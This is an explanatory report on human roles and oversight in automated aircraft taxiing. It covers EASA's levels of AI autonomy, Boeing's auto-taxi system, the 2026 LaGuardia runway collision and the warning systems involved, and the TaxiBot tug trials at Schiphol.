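# Human roles and oversight in automated aircraft taxiing and ground operations

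## How aircraft move on the ground and who is responsible

Taxiing is the movement of an aircraft along the ground between its parking stand and the runway. On an airliner, the pilots taxi by hand, although the same aircraft flies most of its journey on autopilot and many types can land automatically. The pilots follow a route that an air traffic controller gives them by radio and steer by looking out of the window. In automated taxiing, a machine steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises, correcting or stopping it when necessary. Companies and research institutes have tested several versions, and related projects cover tugs, traffic-planning software and driverless airport vehicles. Each of these systems takes over a task that a particular person does now.

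### From the stand to the runway

The airliner begins on the apron, the area where aircraft park and ground crews service them. Its two pilots are the captain, who is normally the pilot in command and has legal charge of the aircraft, and the first officer. Before the aircraft moves, they study the airport chart and the route they expect. CAAS's *Flight Crew Procedures and Training During Taxi Operations*, guidance from Singapore's aviation regulator, calls for crews to plan the taxi as carefully as any other phase of the flight.

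Most airliners park nose-in and cannot easily back out under their own power, so a tug pushes them. According to Garcia, Vo and colleagues (2025) in *Towards More Automated Airport Ground Operations Including Engine-Off Taxiing Techniques*, the captain starts this pushback by asking the controller for clearance, which the controller grants after checking that the movement is safe and that the flight is keeping to its planned off-block time (when it should leave the stand). A member of the ground crew talks to the cockpit over a headset. The captain releases the parking brake, and the tug driver then pushes and steers the aircraft. The pilots cannot see behind them, so the captain depends on ground crew to watch the tail and wingtips and give a warning.

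The pilots start the engines during or just after the push, once the person on the headset has confirmed that the area around the engines is clear. Then the captain sets the parking brake, the ground crew disconnect the tug, and one of them signals from the side that people and equipment are out of the way. Steering has now passed from the tug driver to the captain. This handover is easy because the aircraft is standing still with its brake on and both sides confirm the change.

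Next the first officer calls the ground controller, who directs aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways, the marked roads between apron and runway. The controller replies with a taxi clearance that lists the taxiways by letter, the runway to head for, and any point where the aircraft must stop. The first officer writes it down and reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. A misheard letter can send an airliner down the wrong taxiway or onto a runway, and the readback is a routine chance to catch the error before the aircraft moves.

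The captain steers with the tiller, a hand control for the nose wheel, and sets the speed with throttles and brakes. *Automation of Taxiing* (Bursík, Kraus and Štumper, 2017) describes how the crew work out their position by comparing the signs outside with the chart. They read their speed from an instrument but judge acceleration by feel, to avoid jolting the passengers. The usual limits are about 30 knots on a straight and 10 in a turn. Bursík and colleagues think manual taxiing takes up most of the taxiing pilot's mental capacity, which is one reason the first officer follows the chart, calls out the turns, handles the radio and helps watch the wing and the traffic.

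The ground controller looks for conflicts along each aircraft's route, changes the route if necessary and decides who gives way at a junction. The controller also has to get each aircraft to the runway in time for its place in the departure sequence. At large airports, an advanced surface movement guidance and control system (A-SMGCS) helps with this. It combines surveillance, routing, guidance and control functions, and is most familiar for its radar picture of ground traffic. ICAO's *Manual of Surface Movement Guidance and Control Systems* dates the first international guidance on such systems, then without "advanced" in the name, to 1979. How much the equipment does beyond displaying traffic varies. *Towards Full ATC Automation for Aircraft Ground movement*, a 2024 German Aerospace Center (DLR) paper by Nöhren, Schaper and Tyburzy, describes typical systems in operation as displaying flight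 plans, positions and sometimes lit stop bars, without proposing solutions. According to the paper, ground controllers at most airports still do everything manually, from working out the best routes and sequence to speaking the clearances.

The aircraft stops before the runway at a painted line, often with a row of red lights. It may not enter or cross a runway without a specific clearance. If the route crosses another runway, the ground controller has to coordinate the crossing with the tower controller, who is responsible for the runways. Near the departure runway, the ground controller hands the flight to the tower controller, the first officer changes frequency, and the tower controller clears the crew to line up and take off. Airports divide this work differently. In Frankfurt, the airport's own staff manage the taxi phase, while at Paris Charles de Gaulle it is split between organisations.

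### The pilot in command's authority

So five or more people have helped move the aircraft a few kilometres, and for part of the way the person steering was not a pilot. The law nevertheless starts with one person's responsibility. Under the US rule, section 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The permission to break other rules in an emergency applies only in flight, but the responsibility also applies on the taxiway.

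A separate rule for airlines, section 121.533 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), puts the captain in command of the aircraft and crew "during flight time". US regulations count flight time from the moment the aircraft moves under its own power for the purpose of flight, so it includes ordinary taxiing but not pushback. The definition would be a poor fit for an airliner that a tug pulled all the way to the runway with its engines off, because the aircraft would be heading for takeoff but not moving under its own power.

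ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the international rule in *Rules of the Air*, Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and must ensure that it is operated according to the rules, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. The rule was written with a co-pilot in mind, but as worded it makes a captain who lets software steer as responsible as one who lets the first officer steer.

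Avoiding collisions is part of that responsibility. Under the *Rules of the Air*, two taxiing aircraft meeting head-on must stop or turn right, and when two aircraft's paths cross, the one with the other on its right gives way. No rule relieves the pilot in command of the duty to take whatever action best averts a collision. A taxi clearance permits an aircraft to use a route but does not guarantee that the route is empty, especially on an apron full of service vehicles. The controller helps keep traffic apart, but only the pilots can brake. Garcia and colleagues state that pilots are currently responsible for preventing ground collisions, and add that handing navigation to software would reopen the question of liability.

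### Why taxiing stayed manual

Automatic landing is in one respect an easier problem than automatic taxiing, because it is so well defined. Radio beams mark a single line down to a single runway, and controllers keep that runway clear. A taxi route has junctions, tight corners and other people on it, but no radio beam to follow.

Satellite positioning alone does not fill the gap. According to Bursík and colleagues, its accuracy and integrity barely meet the requirements for taxiing, if at all, and its main weakness is the time to alert, the delay between a position becoming unreliable and the system warning of it. An aircraft at cruising altitude can drift for some seconds without harm, but a taxiway may be only 23 metres wide. A Boeing 777-300ER has a wingspan of nearly 65 metres, so its wings extend far over the grass or whatever stands beside the apron lane. The wheels also have to stay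 on the pavement in turns, where the main landing gear cuts inside the path of the nose wheel. Satellite receivers also cannot detect obstacles such as baggage carts.

Aircraft share the ground with other traffic. Nöhren and colleagues list pushback trucks, fuel trucks, baggage carts, buses and maintenance vehicles, which should keep clear of taxiing aircraft but sometimes do not. An automatic planner would need to know the position and intentions of every aircraft and vehicle. Instructions come mostly by voice, and crews can mishear or misunderstand them. Boeing (2025) gives this as one reason for its work on "digital taxi", which would send the crew a single set of taxi instructions as text and maps. A text link between controllers and pilots already exists, but DLR's researchers consider it too slow for closely timed ground traffic, because the message takes time to arrive and the pilot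 takes more time to notice it and act.

Steering machinery is less of an obstacle to automated taxiing than it was. On older designs such as the Boeing 737, cables run from the steering control to the nose gear, and automation would require extra motors that an airline is unlikely to pay for. On newer designs such as the Airbus A380, the commands travel as electrical signals, and the autopilot can already control the engines, brakes and nose wheel during an automatic landing. In 2017, Bursík and colleagues found that the software and a dependable way of locating the aircraft were missing.

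One argument for starting automation on the ground is that a taxiing aircraft can stop when something goes wrong, while an airborne one cannot. DLR's researchers chose the ground controller's job for their experiment in full automation for this reason. Stopping is unsafe, however, when an aircraft is halfway across an active runway, and the mode they use for trials leaves runway crossings to the human controller.

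### Moving, planning and watching

Taxiing involves moving the vehicle, planning its route and watching for danger. A machine can take over any one of these tasks while people keep the others, so "automated taxiing" need not mean that the whole job is automated.

Moving an aircraft along a route is a control loop. A computer continuously compares the aircraft's position and speed with the ideal route, calculates the deviation, and converts it into a nose-wheel angle, a braking force and an engine setting. It can do this without information about why the route was chosen or whether a truck is in the way.

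Software can take over planning from controllers while pilots still steer the aircraft, as DLR's prototype, AutoTraMICS, demonstrates in a simulation of Hamburg Airport. It finds the shortest route for each aircraft and calculates an expected time for every point along it. A genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate plans and improves on the better ones, then alters waiting times, routes and speeds until no two aircraft conflict. If an aircraft deviates from its planned position or timing by more than a set margin, the software recalculates. People playing the pilots receive clearances as digital messages, and some make mistakes on purpose. The controller supervises and handles runway crossings and any deadlock the algorithm cannot resolve. The controller can also switch the system to manual, in which case the software still suggests routes and the controller gives them to pilots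 by voice. The prototype leaves out ground vehicles, so it has not been tested with much of the mixed traffic that makes real aprons difficult to manage.

Watching for danger differs from the other two tasks because several parties can do it at once. A lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, finds obstacles in the dark but cannot detect whether a stop bar is lit. A camera can read signs and stop bars, though fog or snow may block its view. A pilot can look out of the window at the same time. Once software is steering, however, the pilot has the new task of monitoring the software in addition to watching the taxiway.

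### EASA's scale of AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale for how far such a handover goes. In March 2024, EASA set out the sub-levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. A later paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities adds a Level 0 at the bottom (EASA, 2026). In the table, the 2A example comes from EASA's concept paper, and the 2B example is the stated target of ASTAIR, a European research project. The other examples are illustrations, not EASA rulings.

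| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | Example on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Software compiles taxi-time statistics from radar tracks |
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps a person acquire or analyse information | Full | A cockpit display highlights vehicles near the route |
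| 1B: human assistance | Helps a person choose | Full | Software suggests a taxi route; the controller decides and speaks the clearance |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions automatically under a person's direction | Full | Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system steers while the pilots monitor |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | Software issues routine clearances while a controller supervises |
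| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can override for safety after an alert | Limited | A remote operator stops one of a fleet of driverless tractors after an alarm |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A driverless tractor works with nobody overseeing it |

The level depends on who decides and who can intervene, not on how well the system drives. At Level 2, a person can intervene in every decision or action and remains accountable for the operation, while at Level 3A a person can override the system only when safety requires it. Each system is classified by the highest capability it offers, so its level does not drop when a pilot takes back the tiller. Issue 02 applies the scale only to systems that contain machine learning, which excludes a conventional autopilot or a tug that runs on hand-written rules.

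Boeing's auto-taxi system is the most detailed ground case in the concept paper. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that it was demonstrated on a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, as part of a joint project with EASA. According to the concept paper, the system receives the ground controller's clearance over the ordinary radio, reads it back and plans a route. The pilots check the route and activate the system, which then controls thrust, steering and brakes and stops for obstacles, follows them or goes around them. It holds short of a runway unless the clearance allows it to continue. The pilots can disconnect it at any time, and they keep "ultimate authority" over the aircraft's movement.

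The readback fits Level 2A badly. The system sends it without waiting for a pilot's approval, so the pilots have only partial authority over that step, which is characteristic of Level 2B. The case study still classifies the system as 2A because it matches 2A in every other respect. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's general instructions, which tell applicants to classify a system by the highest level it meets and to assume the higher level when in doubt. The readback may be a small function in engineering terms, but controllers rely on it to learn what the crew have understood, and an automatic readback shows only how the software interpreted the clearance. Before the aircraft sets off, the pilots' check of the route should catch an error. It is less clear what would catch one when the controller changes the clearance during taxi, since in the scenario the system adjusts the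 route and reads back the change while the pilots monitor.

None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft allows a separate technical system to do the overseeing instead of a human. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation. Issue 02 treats accountability for Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. For Level 3, EASA's September conference paper still included the question of who remains responsible for a decision in its list of questions for regulators to ask.

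## The 2026 Air Canada ground collision and airport warning systems

Most of the automation that airports use on their runways and taxiways today only warns a person, who then has to act. On the night of 22 March 2026, at LaGuardia Airport in New York, a landing Air Canada jet hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the runway, and both pilots died. LaGuardia had more of this warning equipment at the time than most US airports.

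### The collision at LaGuardia

The aircraft was a CRJ-900, a regional jet that Jazz Aviation was flying from Montreal under the Air Canada name with 72 passengers and two flight attendants. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries, including the two firefighters in the truck. The report is preliminary and does not name a cause.

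The truck was responding to an emergency that the crew of another aircraft had declared near terminal B about six minutes earlier. Seven vehicles set out from the fire station and had to cross runway 4 to get there. Two controllers were in the tower. The ground controller, who was also in charge of the shift, was coordinating the emergency, and the tower controller had taken over the ground controller's radio frequency in addition to the tower frequency.

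The table gives times before the impact, which happened at about 23:37:24. Truck 1 is the radio name of the fire truck the jet struck, and Truck 7 is the vehicle meant to lead the convoy.

| Seconds before impact | The jet | The trucks and the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | Five miles out | The tower controller clears the jet to land |
| 97 | 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing | Truck 7 calls the tower, but another transmission blocks the call |
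| 33 | At 287 feet | Red warning lights come on at the crossing; Truck 1 is standing 460 feet from the runway |
| 20 | At 130 feet, 4,400 feet from the crossing | The controller clears Truck 1 "and company" to cross |
| 17 | At 87 feet | Truck 1's crew read back the clearance and start moving |
| 12 | At 30 feet, 2,550 feet from the crossing | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop; the truck keeps accelerating |
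| 7 | Main wheels touch down at 128 knots | Truck 1 passes the hold line at 24 mph |
| 4 | Brakes and reverse thrust begin | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again; it is doing 29 mph, just over 100 feet from the runway |
| 3 | Still braking | The red lights go out |
| 2 | Nose wheel touches down, 400 feet from the crossing | Truck 1 enters the runway |

The jet was still moving at about 90 knots at the last recorded reading. The controller had cleared both the jet and the truck to use the same piece of runway, less than two minutes apart. The blocked radio call may have mattered a good deal. If the controller had heard it, the request to cross would have come when the jet was more than a minute and a half away. Instead, the conversation about crossing took place in the last 40 seconds before the collision.

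It was dark, with light rain and visibility of several miles. The firefighter operating Truck 1's turret remembered hearing "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but did not know whom it was for. The controller had just been talking to another aircraft, so the crew may have thought the words were meant for someone else. When the turret operator heard the call again, this time with the truck's name, he realised that they had entered the runway, and he saw the jet's lights as the truck turned left. The driver of Truck 7 had also seen the jet and called "stop" over the radio. The preliminary report does not include an account from Truck 1's driver.

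The cockpit voice recorder picked up the truck's clearance, so the pilots could have heard it, but the NTSB has not said whether they noticed it. The plane was 130 feet above the ground at the time, with the first officer flying. The captain took control at touchdown. Just before the recording ended, the rudder moved about six degrees to the left, possibly because a pilot was trying to avoid the truck.

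The preliminary report also does not explain why the controller cleared the truck or why its crew drove past red lights. On staffing, the NTSB found that two controllers were on duty, which matched the normal night schedule. In August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and employs the controllers, was moving to dismiss two controllers who had gone home early that night. Funk (2026), in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*, cited a government official for the one-hour figure. Neither article establishes that the early departures contributed to the crash.

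### Alarms in the tower

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, performs the surveillance and alerting functions of an A-SMGCS. It combines radar with signals from transponders, radio units that identify aircraft and vehicles and help locate them. The software uses this data to build a track for each target, which estimates its position and movement. If two tracks are likely to conflict on a runway, an alarm sounds in the tower and a warning appears on the controllers' displays. A controller then has to work out who is in danger and call them by radio, and the driver or pilot has to hear the call, understand it and brake.

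No alarm sounded at LaGuardia. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and they stood so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. ASDE-X displayed only two targets for the seven vehicles and could not form a track reliable enough to compare with the jet's. Accepting weaker tracks would make such a miss less likely, but it would presumably also produce more false alarms, and controllers learn to discount an alarm that is usually wrong.

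It is not clear that an alarm would have prevented the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two days later that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had said this needed more work. The timings suggest that an alarm would have given a few seconds' more warning. ASDE-X works from positions and movements, so it had no conflict to detect while the truck was standing still, and the truck began to move only 17 seconds before the impact. The controller noticed the danger without an alarm about five seconds after the truck began to move. Those five seconds could still have been enough, because the truck was moving slowly then and had more than 400 feet to go. By the second call to stop, a driver who took one second to react would have had about 60 feet left to stop a heavy truck on a wet surface, which would have required braking at nearly half the acceleration of gravity.

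A vehicle transponder supplies the track that the alarm depends on and puts the vehicle's name on the controller's screen, where an unequipped vehicle appears only as a blue diamond (FAA, 2026). The transponder does not itself issue a warning, and it would not have given the controller any new information about the jet, which was already on the display.

No federal rule requires airports to fit transponders to their vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Collision at LaGuardia Airport Spotlights Longstanding Concerns Over Runway Safety* (2026). In May 2025, the FAA urged airports to install them. After the crash, it sped up a plan to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles for $16.5 million, or roughly $8,700 each. The Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, has decided to install transponders, CBS News reported.

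### Warnings for drivers and pilots

Runway status lights warn drivers and pilots directly, without relying on a controller. LaGuardia is one of 20 US airports that have them. Red lights set into the taxiway come on automatically when an aircraft is about to land or take off, and a driver who has clearance but sees red lights must stop and check with the tower. The lights take their data from ASDE-X but need a track only for the aircraft on the runway, so the missing transponders did not affect them.

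At LaGuardia, the lights came on 33 seconds before the impact, while Truck 1 was still standing about 300 feet short of the hold line. This was the earliest correct warning anyone received, and it left plenty of time to react. The truck's crew had a clearance from the tower, which they may have trusted more than the lights, and they drove through the red lights. That choice is easier to understand because the lights could have been red in error, though there is no evidence that the crew suspected this.

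The timing of the lights is also a weakness. They are set to go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing, which works for a vehicle waiting at the hold line because it needs longer than that to get onto the runway. But Truck 1 had already passed the line at speed, and the lights went out as it reached the runway's edge, with the jet about three seconds away. The lights would also stay dark in front of a real hazard if the system had no track for the aircraft. In an earlier summary in its *Audit Reports*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general noted that the lights had operational and technical problems.

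A stop bar is a row of red lights at the hold line. The controller normally keeps it lit while traffic must wait and turns it off when giving permission to cross. It gives no countdown, and some airports add an alarm for anyone who crosses it while it is lit. The stop bar protects against a pilot or driver who crosses without permission, but it offers little protection against a mistaken clearance, because the controller who gives the clearance also switches off the lights.

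Truck 1 carried a tablet that displayed nearby aircraft and vehicles and could sound an alert as the truck approached a runway, though it could not detect an impending collision. This kind of alert helps a driver who is lost, but a driver cleared to cross would expect it and could not tell from it that a jet was landing. Investigators kept the tablet to download its data, and the preliminary report does not establish whether the alert sounded.

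Cockpit alerts for an occupied runway depend on position data from whatever is on it. An ADS-B In receiver picks up the positions broadcast by other aircraft and suitably equipped vehicles, and software can turn these into a display or a spoken warning. In March the Congressional Research Service described a Senate-passed bill that would require the receiver on aircraft in most controlled airspace, and a House bill that would allow more alternatives. The truck at LaGuardia was not broadcasting its position. Even if it had been, an alert that waits until the runway is occupied would have come far too late, because the truck entered the runway only about two seconds before the impact.

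To give a more useful alert, the system would have had to predict the crossing while the pilots could still abandon the landing. The main wheels touched down about ten seconds after the truck first moved. For much of that time, a tracking system cannot distinguish a truck that will cross from one that will stop at the hold line. An alert early enough to help would therefore also interrupt some safe landings.

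### How often runway incursions happen

The FAA defines a runway incursion as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area used for landing and takeoff (Healey, Debban and colleagues, 2026, *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report*). An incursion need not involve a near miss. The FAA grades incursions from A to D. In Category A, the parties narrowly avoid a collision. In Category B, there is a significant chance of a collision. A Category D event has little immediate consequence for safety.

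The United States has had around 1,700 runway incursions a year since 2022. The FAA Safety Team's *New HNL Go-Around Procedures and RSAT Notes* (2026) reported more than 1,600 for 2025, down about 1%, but a 44% rise in Categories A and B. Ryan, in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, calculated that this would be an increase from nine to 13, and noted that the FAA notice did not specify whether it used fiscal or calendar years. Four more events in a year are weak evidence of a trend. In Canada, total incursions reached a record 639 in 2024 while high-risk cases stayed at about one a year, according to the Canadian Press's *Runway safety incidents on the rise in Canada* (2026), so the total is a poor guide to the number of near-collisions.

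Pilots account for most US incursions. The FAA attributed 56 of the 97 incursions in January 2026 (58%) to pilots, 22 (23%) to drivers or pedestrians and 17 (18%) to controllers, according to figures reproduced in FOD News' *FAA Report*. The inspector general found a similar pilot share, nearly 62%, for the 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024.

These categories record whose action led to the incursion, but the best remedy is sometimes to change the taxiway layout. Healey and colleagues list 19 layout features that confuse pilots, such as a taxiway that leads straight from the apron onto a runway. At 98 locations where airports made changes, incursions fell by an average of 77%. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the programme chose places with unusually bad records, but the drop is large enough to make repainting and rebuilding taxiways a serious alternative to automation.

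Collisions on taxiways and aprons do not count as runway incursions, and there is much less official data on them. In 2019 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the FAA develop a process for analysing incidents on the apron. The airline association IATA counted 16 accidents of all kinds in North America in 2025, with ground damage among the most common types of incident, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. These figures do not include a rate for taxiway collisions.

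### Whether automated taxiing would have prevented the crash

An automated taxi system aboard the jet would not have helped, because the jet was landing. Automatic emergency braking could hardly have stopped it before the crossing either. The crossing was 1,450 feet ahead when the main wheels touched down, and stopping in that distance from 128 knots would have required an immediate, constant deceleration of about half the acceleration of gravity. Airliners cannot normally brake that hard on a wet runway.

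Automating the truck might have helped, depending on the rules in its software. The Boeing system's rule is to hold short of a runway without a clearance. Truck 1 had a clearance, so software with only that rule would have read the clearance back and driven on. Software that also stopped the truck at red runway status lights would have kept it off the runway. An automatic brake linked to the lights could do the same for a truck with a human driver, although it would sometimes delay a fire crew when the lights are wrong.

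Software could have interrupted the events leading to the collision earlier by checking the crossing clearance against arriving traffic before the controller gave it. DLR's AutoTraMICS prototype, which leaves runway crossings to the controller, would not have done this. Digital requests would have avoided the blocked radio call. Automating routine taxi instructions might also have saved a second or two at the end, when the controller finished speaking to another aircraft before telling the truck to stop.

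The case for automated taxiing is stronger for incursions in which a pilot takes a wrong turn or crosses a hold line without permission. A system that follows the cleared route and stops at the line addresses both errors, provided it has interpreted the clearance correctly. But the pilots' share of roughly 60% overstates how many incursions such a system could prevent. The count includes landings and takeoffs on the wrong runway, and it covers airports such as Van Nuys and Phoenix Deer Valley, where much of the traffic is private or training flights in aircraft unlikely to get this equipment soon.

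People need a faster way to intervene than the radio calls used at LaGuardia. According to *Future Ground Handling* (de Vos, 2026), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants people to be able to stop automated ground equipment without delay. Truck 1 covered roughly 300 feet between the controller's first and second calls to stop, although the radio was working and the crew could hear it. A stop button connected to the truck's brakes would have removed the delay in understanding the call, but the controller would still have needed time to notice the conflict and press the button.

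## TaxiBot, a tug that the pilot steers

TaxiBot is an aircraft tug that the pilot steers from the cockpit. It tows an airliner from the stand to a point near the runway with the main engines off, which saves fuel and cuts noise and fumes on the apron. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began the project in 2006, the French manufacturer TLD builds the tug, and TLD's sister company Smart Airport Systems supplies it to airports. At LaGuardia, the controller who saw the danger had only a radio to stop the truck, whereas a TaxiBot has two people at controls, the pilot in the cockpit and a driver in the tug's cab. The difficulty is passing control between them quickly enough while making sure both know who has it.

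### How the pilot steers and brakes

An ordinary tug cannot tow a loaded airliner to the runway at taxiing speed without risking damage to the nose gear, the leg and wheels under the aircraft's nose. Aircraft manufacturers limit both the peak force on the nose gear and the repeated smaller forces that cause fatigue. A pushback is short and slow enough to stay within these limits. In AviationPros' *Towing Technology Put to the Test* (2020), Vincent Metz of Smart Airport Systems explains that a long, fast tow with full tanks and a full cabin would exceed them. Braking is a particular problem because the aircraft keeps pushing forward against the slowing tug through the nose gear.

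TaxiBot relies on the aircraft for braking. According to Airbus (2025), the tug clamps the nose gear and lifts the nose wheel onto a pivoting platform. When the pilot turns the tiller, the nose wheel turns as usual and the platform turns with it. According to the maker's patent, *Towbarless airplane tug*, a sensor measures the angle between the platform and the tug's chassis, and a controller steers the tug's wheels so that the tug moves in the direction the pilot has chosen.

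To slow down, the pilot presses the ordinary brake pedals, which act on the aircraft's main wheels. Force sensors at the platform detect the aircraft dragging on the tug, and the controller reduces the tug's drive until both slow together. Pistons between the platform and the chassis absorb jolts that would otherwise reach the nose gear.

A computer controls the acceleration. It stores a map of the airport with a speed limit for each area, and the tug speeds up to that limit unless the pilot brakes. In AviationPros' *TLD Demos The Taxibot*, an account of an early demonstration, IAI's project director Ran Braier compares this to a car with an automatic gearbox, which starts to roll when the driver releases the brake. The top speed is about 22 knots, below the usual 30 on a straight. In a queue of aircraft, an algorithm sets a slow, steady pace to avoid constant stopping and starting. This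 is "about the only time" the pilot is not in command, according to the article, although the pilot's brakes presumably still work then. TaxiBot falls short of automated taxiing because the pilot still steers, brakes and looks out for other traffic.

### Two changes of control

Control of the tug passes between the driver and the captain twice on each departure. The driver couples the tug to the aircraft and pushes it back as usual. Airside's *Remote towing* (2018) calls this Driver Control Mode. After the push, the tug switches to Pilot Control Mode, and the captain taxis with the tug still attached. Near the runway, the captain stops and asks the driver to disengage. The driver uncouples the tug and takes it back to the gates for the next flight, and the aircraft continues on its own engines.

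The first change is less obvious than the end of an ordinary pushback because the tug stays where it is and only the mode changes. The pilot and the driver could each think the other was steering, so a clear mode indication and a spoken confirmation matter more here.

Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, set out who is responsible at each stage in a question-and-answer document, published as Smart Airport Systems' *Schiphol Feasibility Study Confirms 'TaxiBot' as Integral to Sustainable Taxiing Program*. The ground handling company is responsible for operating the tug before it is attached to an aircraft, the pilot is responsible while it is attached, and air traffic control manages the traffic. Read literally, this makes the pilot responsible even during pushback, when the driver is steering and the pilot cannot see where the tail is going. This fits the captain's general authority over the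 aircraft, but the captain would be answering for a movement that only the driver and ground crew can judge.

### Trials and service at Schiphol

Schiphol has a strong reason to want such a tug, because its farthest runway, the Polderbaan, is an average of 20 minutes' taxi from the terminal. The airport ran its first trial between March and August 2020, using Boeing 737s. *Sustainable taxiing* (Bresser and Prent, 2021) describes more than 170 tests on more than 25 days, including runs in the dark and with various uncoupling points. The pandemic had reduced traffic, which made testing easy but left few flights to test with, and the tug took only eight aircraft to the runway in the way that saves fuel.

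Schiphol's *Sustainable taxiing uses half the fuel of standard taxi process* reports savings of around 50% of taxi fuel, and up to 65% on the way to the Polderbaan. The sample was only eight aircraft, but a simple calculation gives the same figures. Jet engines need two to seven minutes to warm up before takeoff, according to Schiphol's fact sheet *Sustainable taxiing and the Taxibot*. A seven-minute warm-up takes up half of the airport's average 14-minute taxi to the runway and about a third of the 20-minute trip to the Polderbaan, which leaves savings of 50% and 65% before counting the tug's own fuel. Schiphol had hoped for 85%, which Airbus still quoted in 2025 for distant runways, but that would require a warm-up of no more than about three minutes.

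The next stage went more slowly than planned. Schiphol had intended to make continual test runs to the Polderbaan, but later switched to eighteen months of studies, simulations and tests, with new procedures to follow from mid-2024. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (the EU's air traffic research partnership) describes one test in which a KLM aircraft moved with its engines off to and from a platform near another runway, the Zwanenburgbaan.

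A TaxiBot first towed a passenger aircraft, a KLM 737, to the Polderbaan runway in December 2024, according to Schiphol's *Taxibot brings KLM passenger aircraft to Polderbaan Runway for the first time*. Schiphol (2026) dates the service with two hybrid tugs to 2022, which must include the test period. Schiphol counts more than one hundred KLM departures since December 2024 on an undated page. The page describes a service for the 737 only, so the count probably predates the electric tug. A hundred departures is a small number for an airport that has several hundred on an ordinary day. IAI once estimated that one tug could handle about 20 aircraft a day, and at that rate a hundred departures would take one tug about five days.

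After tests in March 2026, the electric TaxiBot towed its first easyJet passenger flight on 30 April, according to Avion Tourism's *easyJet and Schiphol use electric TaxiBot to reduce emissions on the ground* (2026). Schiphol says regular use began in May. CAPA's *Amsterdam Schiphol Airport advances sustainability with electric TaxiBot* (2026) reports that the initial rollout covers four A320neos. Menzies Aviation (2026), the ground handler that operates the tug and trains the staff, forecasts that it will save an average of 95 kg of fuel per flight. The "up to 65%" in the launch announcements matches the 2020 figure.

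Schiphol had the world's only electric TaxiBot at the launch and expected three more by the end of the year. It was also working on certification for Embraer jets. An employee still sits in the electric tug to drive it back after uncoupling, according to NL Times' *Schiphol tests world's first electric TaxiBot to take planes to runway* (2026).

### Why the driver stays aboard

In the patent's preferred version, the driver gets out after the pushback, the pilot taxis the aircraft, and the tug returns to the gates by itself. In practice, the driver rides along, partly to drive the tug back.

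The pilot also cannot see the tug. Bresser and Prent, in *Is sustainable taxiing possible at a busy Schiphol*, explain why this matters when an arriving aircraft parks. The pilot normally follows a display at the stand that shows when to stop, and the stand is laid out so that the aircraft will not hit anything on the way in. A TaxiBot sticks out in front of the nose and is almost as wide as the fuselage, so it could hit something that the aircraft alone would clear. A driver therefore has to be in the cab during parking, ready to intervene.

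Handing control from the pilot to the driver takes time, though Bresser and Prent do not say how much. They consider the delay acceptable for one aircraft but a problem for many, because each would have to stop on a busy taxiway during the handover, and the others would queue behind it.

An emergency during the taxi would differ from this planned handover. If a baggage cart pulled out in front of the tug, the driver might see it first, but the pilot has the aircraft's brakes. The patent gives the driver controls for an emergency or a malfunction, but braking hard with the tug would put the load on the nose gear that the design is meant to avoid. It is probably better for the driver to warn the pilot to brake, though a spoken warning takes a second or two, and at 22 knots the aircraft covers about 11 metres each second.

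Uncoupling can also block the taxiway. Bresser and Prent compare an ordinary tug to a vehicle that disconnects in a car park, and TaxiBot to one that does so in a motorway lane. Many of Schiphol's taxiways are one-way, so the aircraft behind cannot overtake without meeting oncoming traffic. A simulation guided by the consultancy To70, in which every departure on the busiest day of the year used a tug with the existing taxiways and procedures, showed that minor delays could become major ones. Tugs can uncouple in old de-icing bays beside the Polderbaan and the Zwanenburgbaan, but uncoupling at the other runways would block the taxiways.

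*Agent-Based Modelling and Analysis of Non-Autonomous Airport Ground Surface Operations*, a separate study from Delft University of Technology, simulated Schiphol using four days of recorded ground traffic. In the simulation, taxi times for departing aircraft rose significantly, especially over long distances. This contradicts IAI's early claim, based on its own simulations, that mixing towed and ordinary aircraft would have no overall effect on taxi times. The tug's lower top speed alone makes that claim hard to believe for a trip as long as the one to the Polderbaan, though the aircraft burns little fuel during the extra minutes.

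### New work for pilots, drivers and controllers

In 2021, Bresser and Prent counted more than 30 prerequisites for routine use of TaxiBot that Schiphol had not yet met. Several concerned procedures, because a tug that goes all the way to the runway changes the order of people's tasks.

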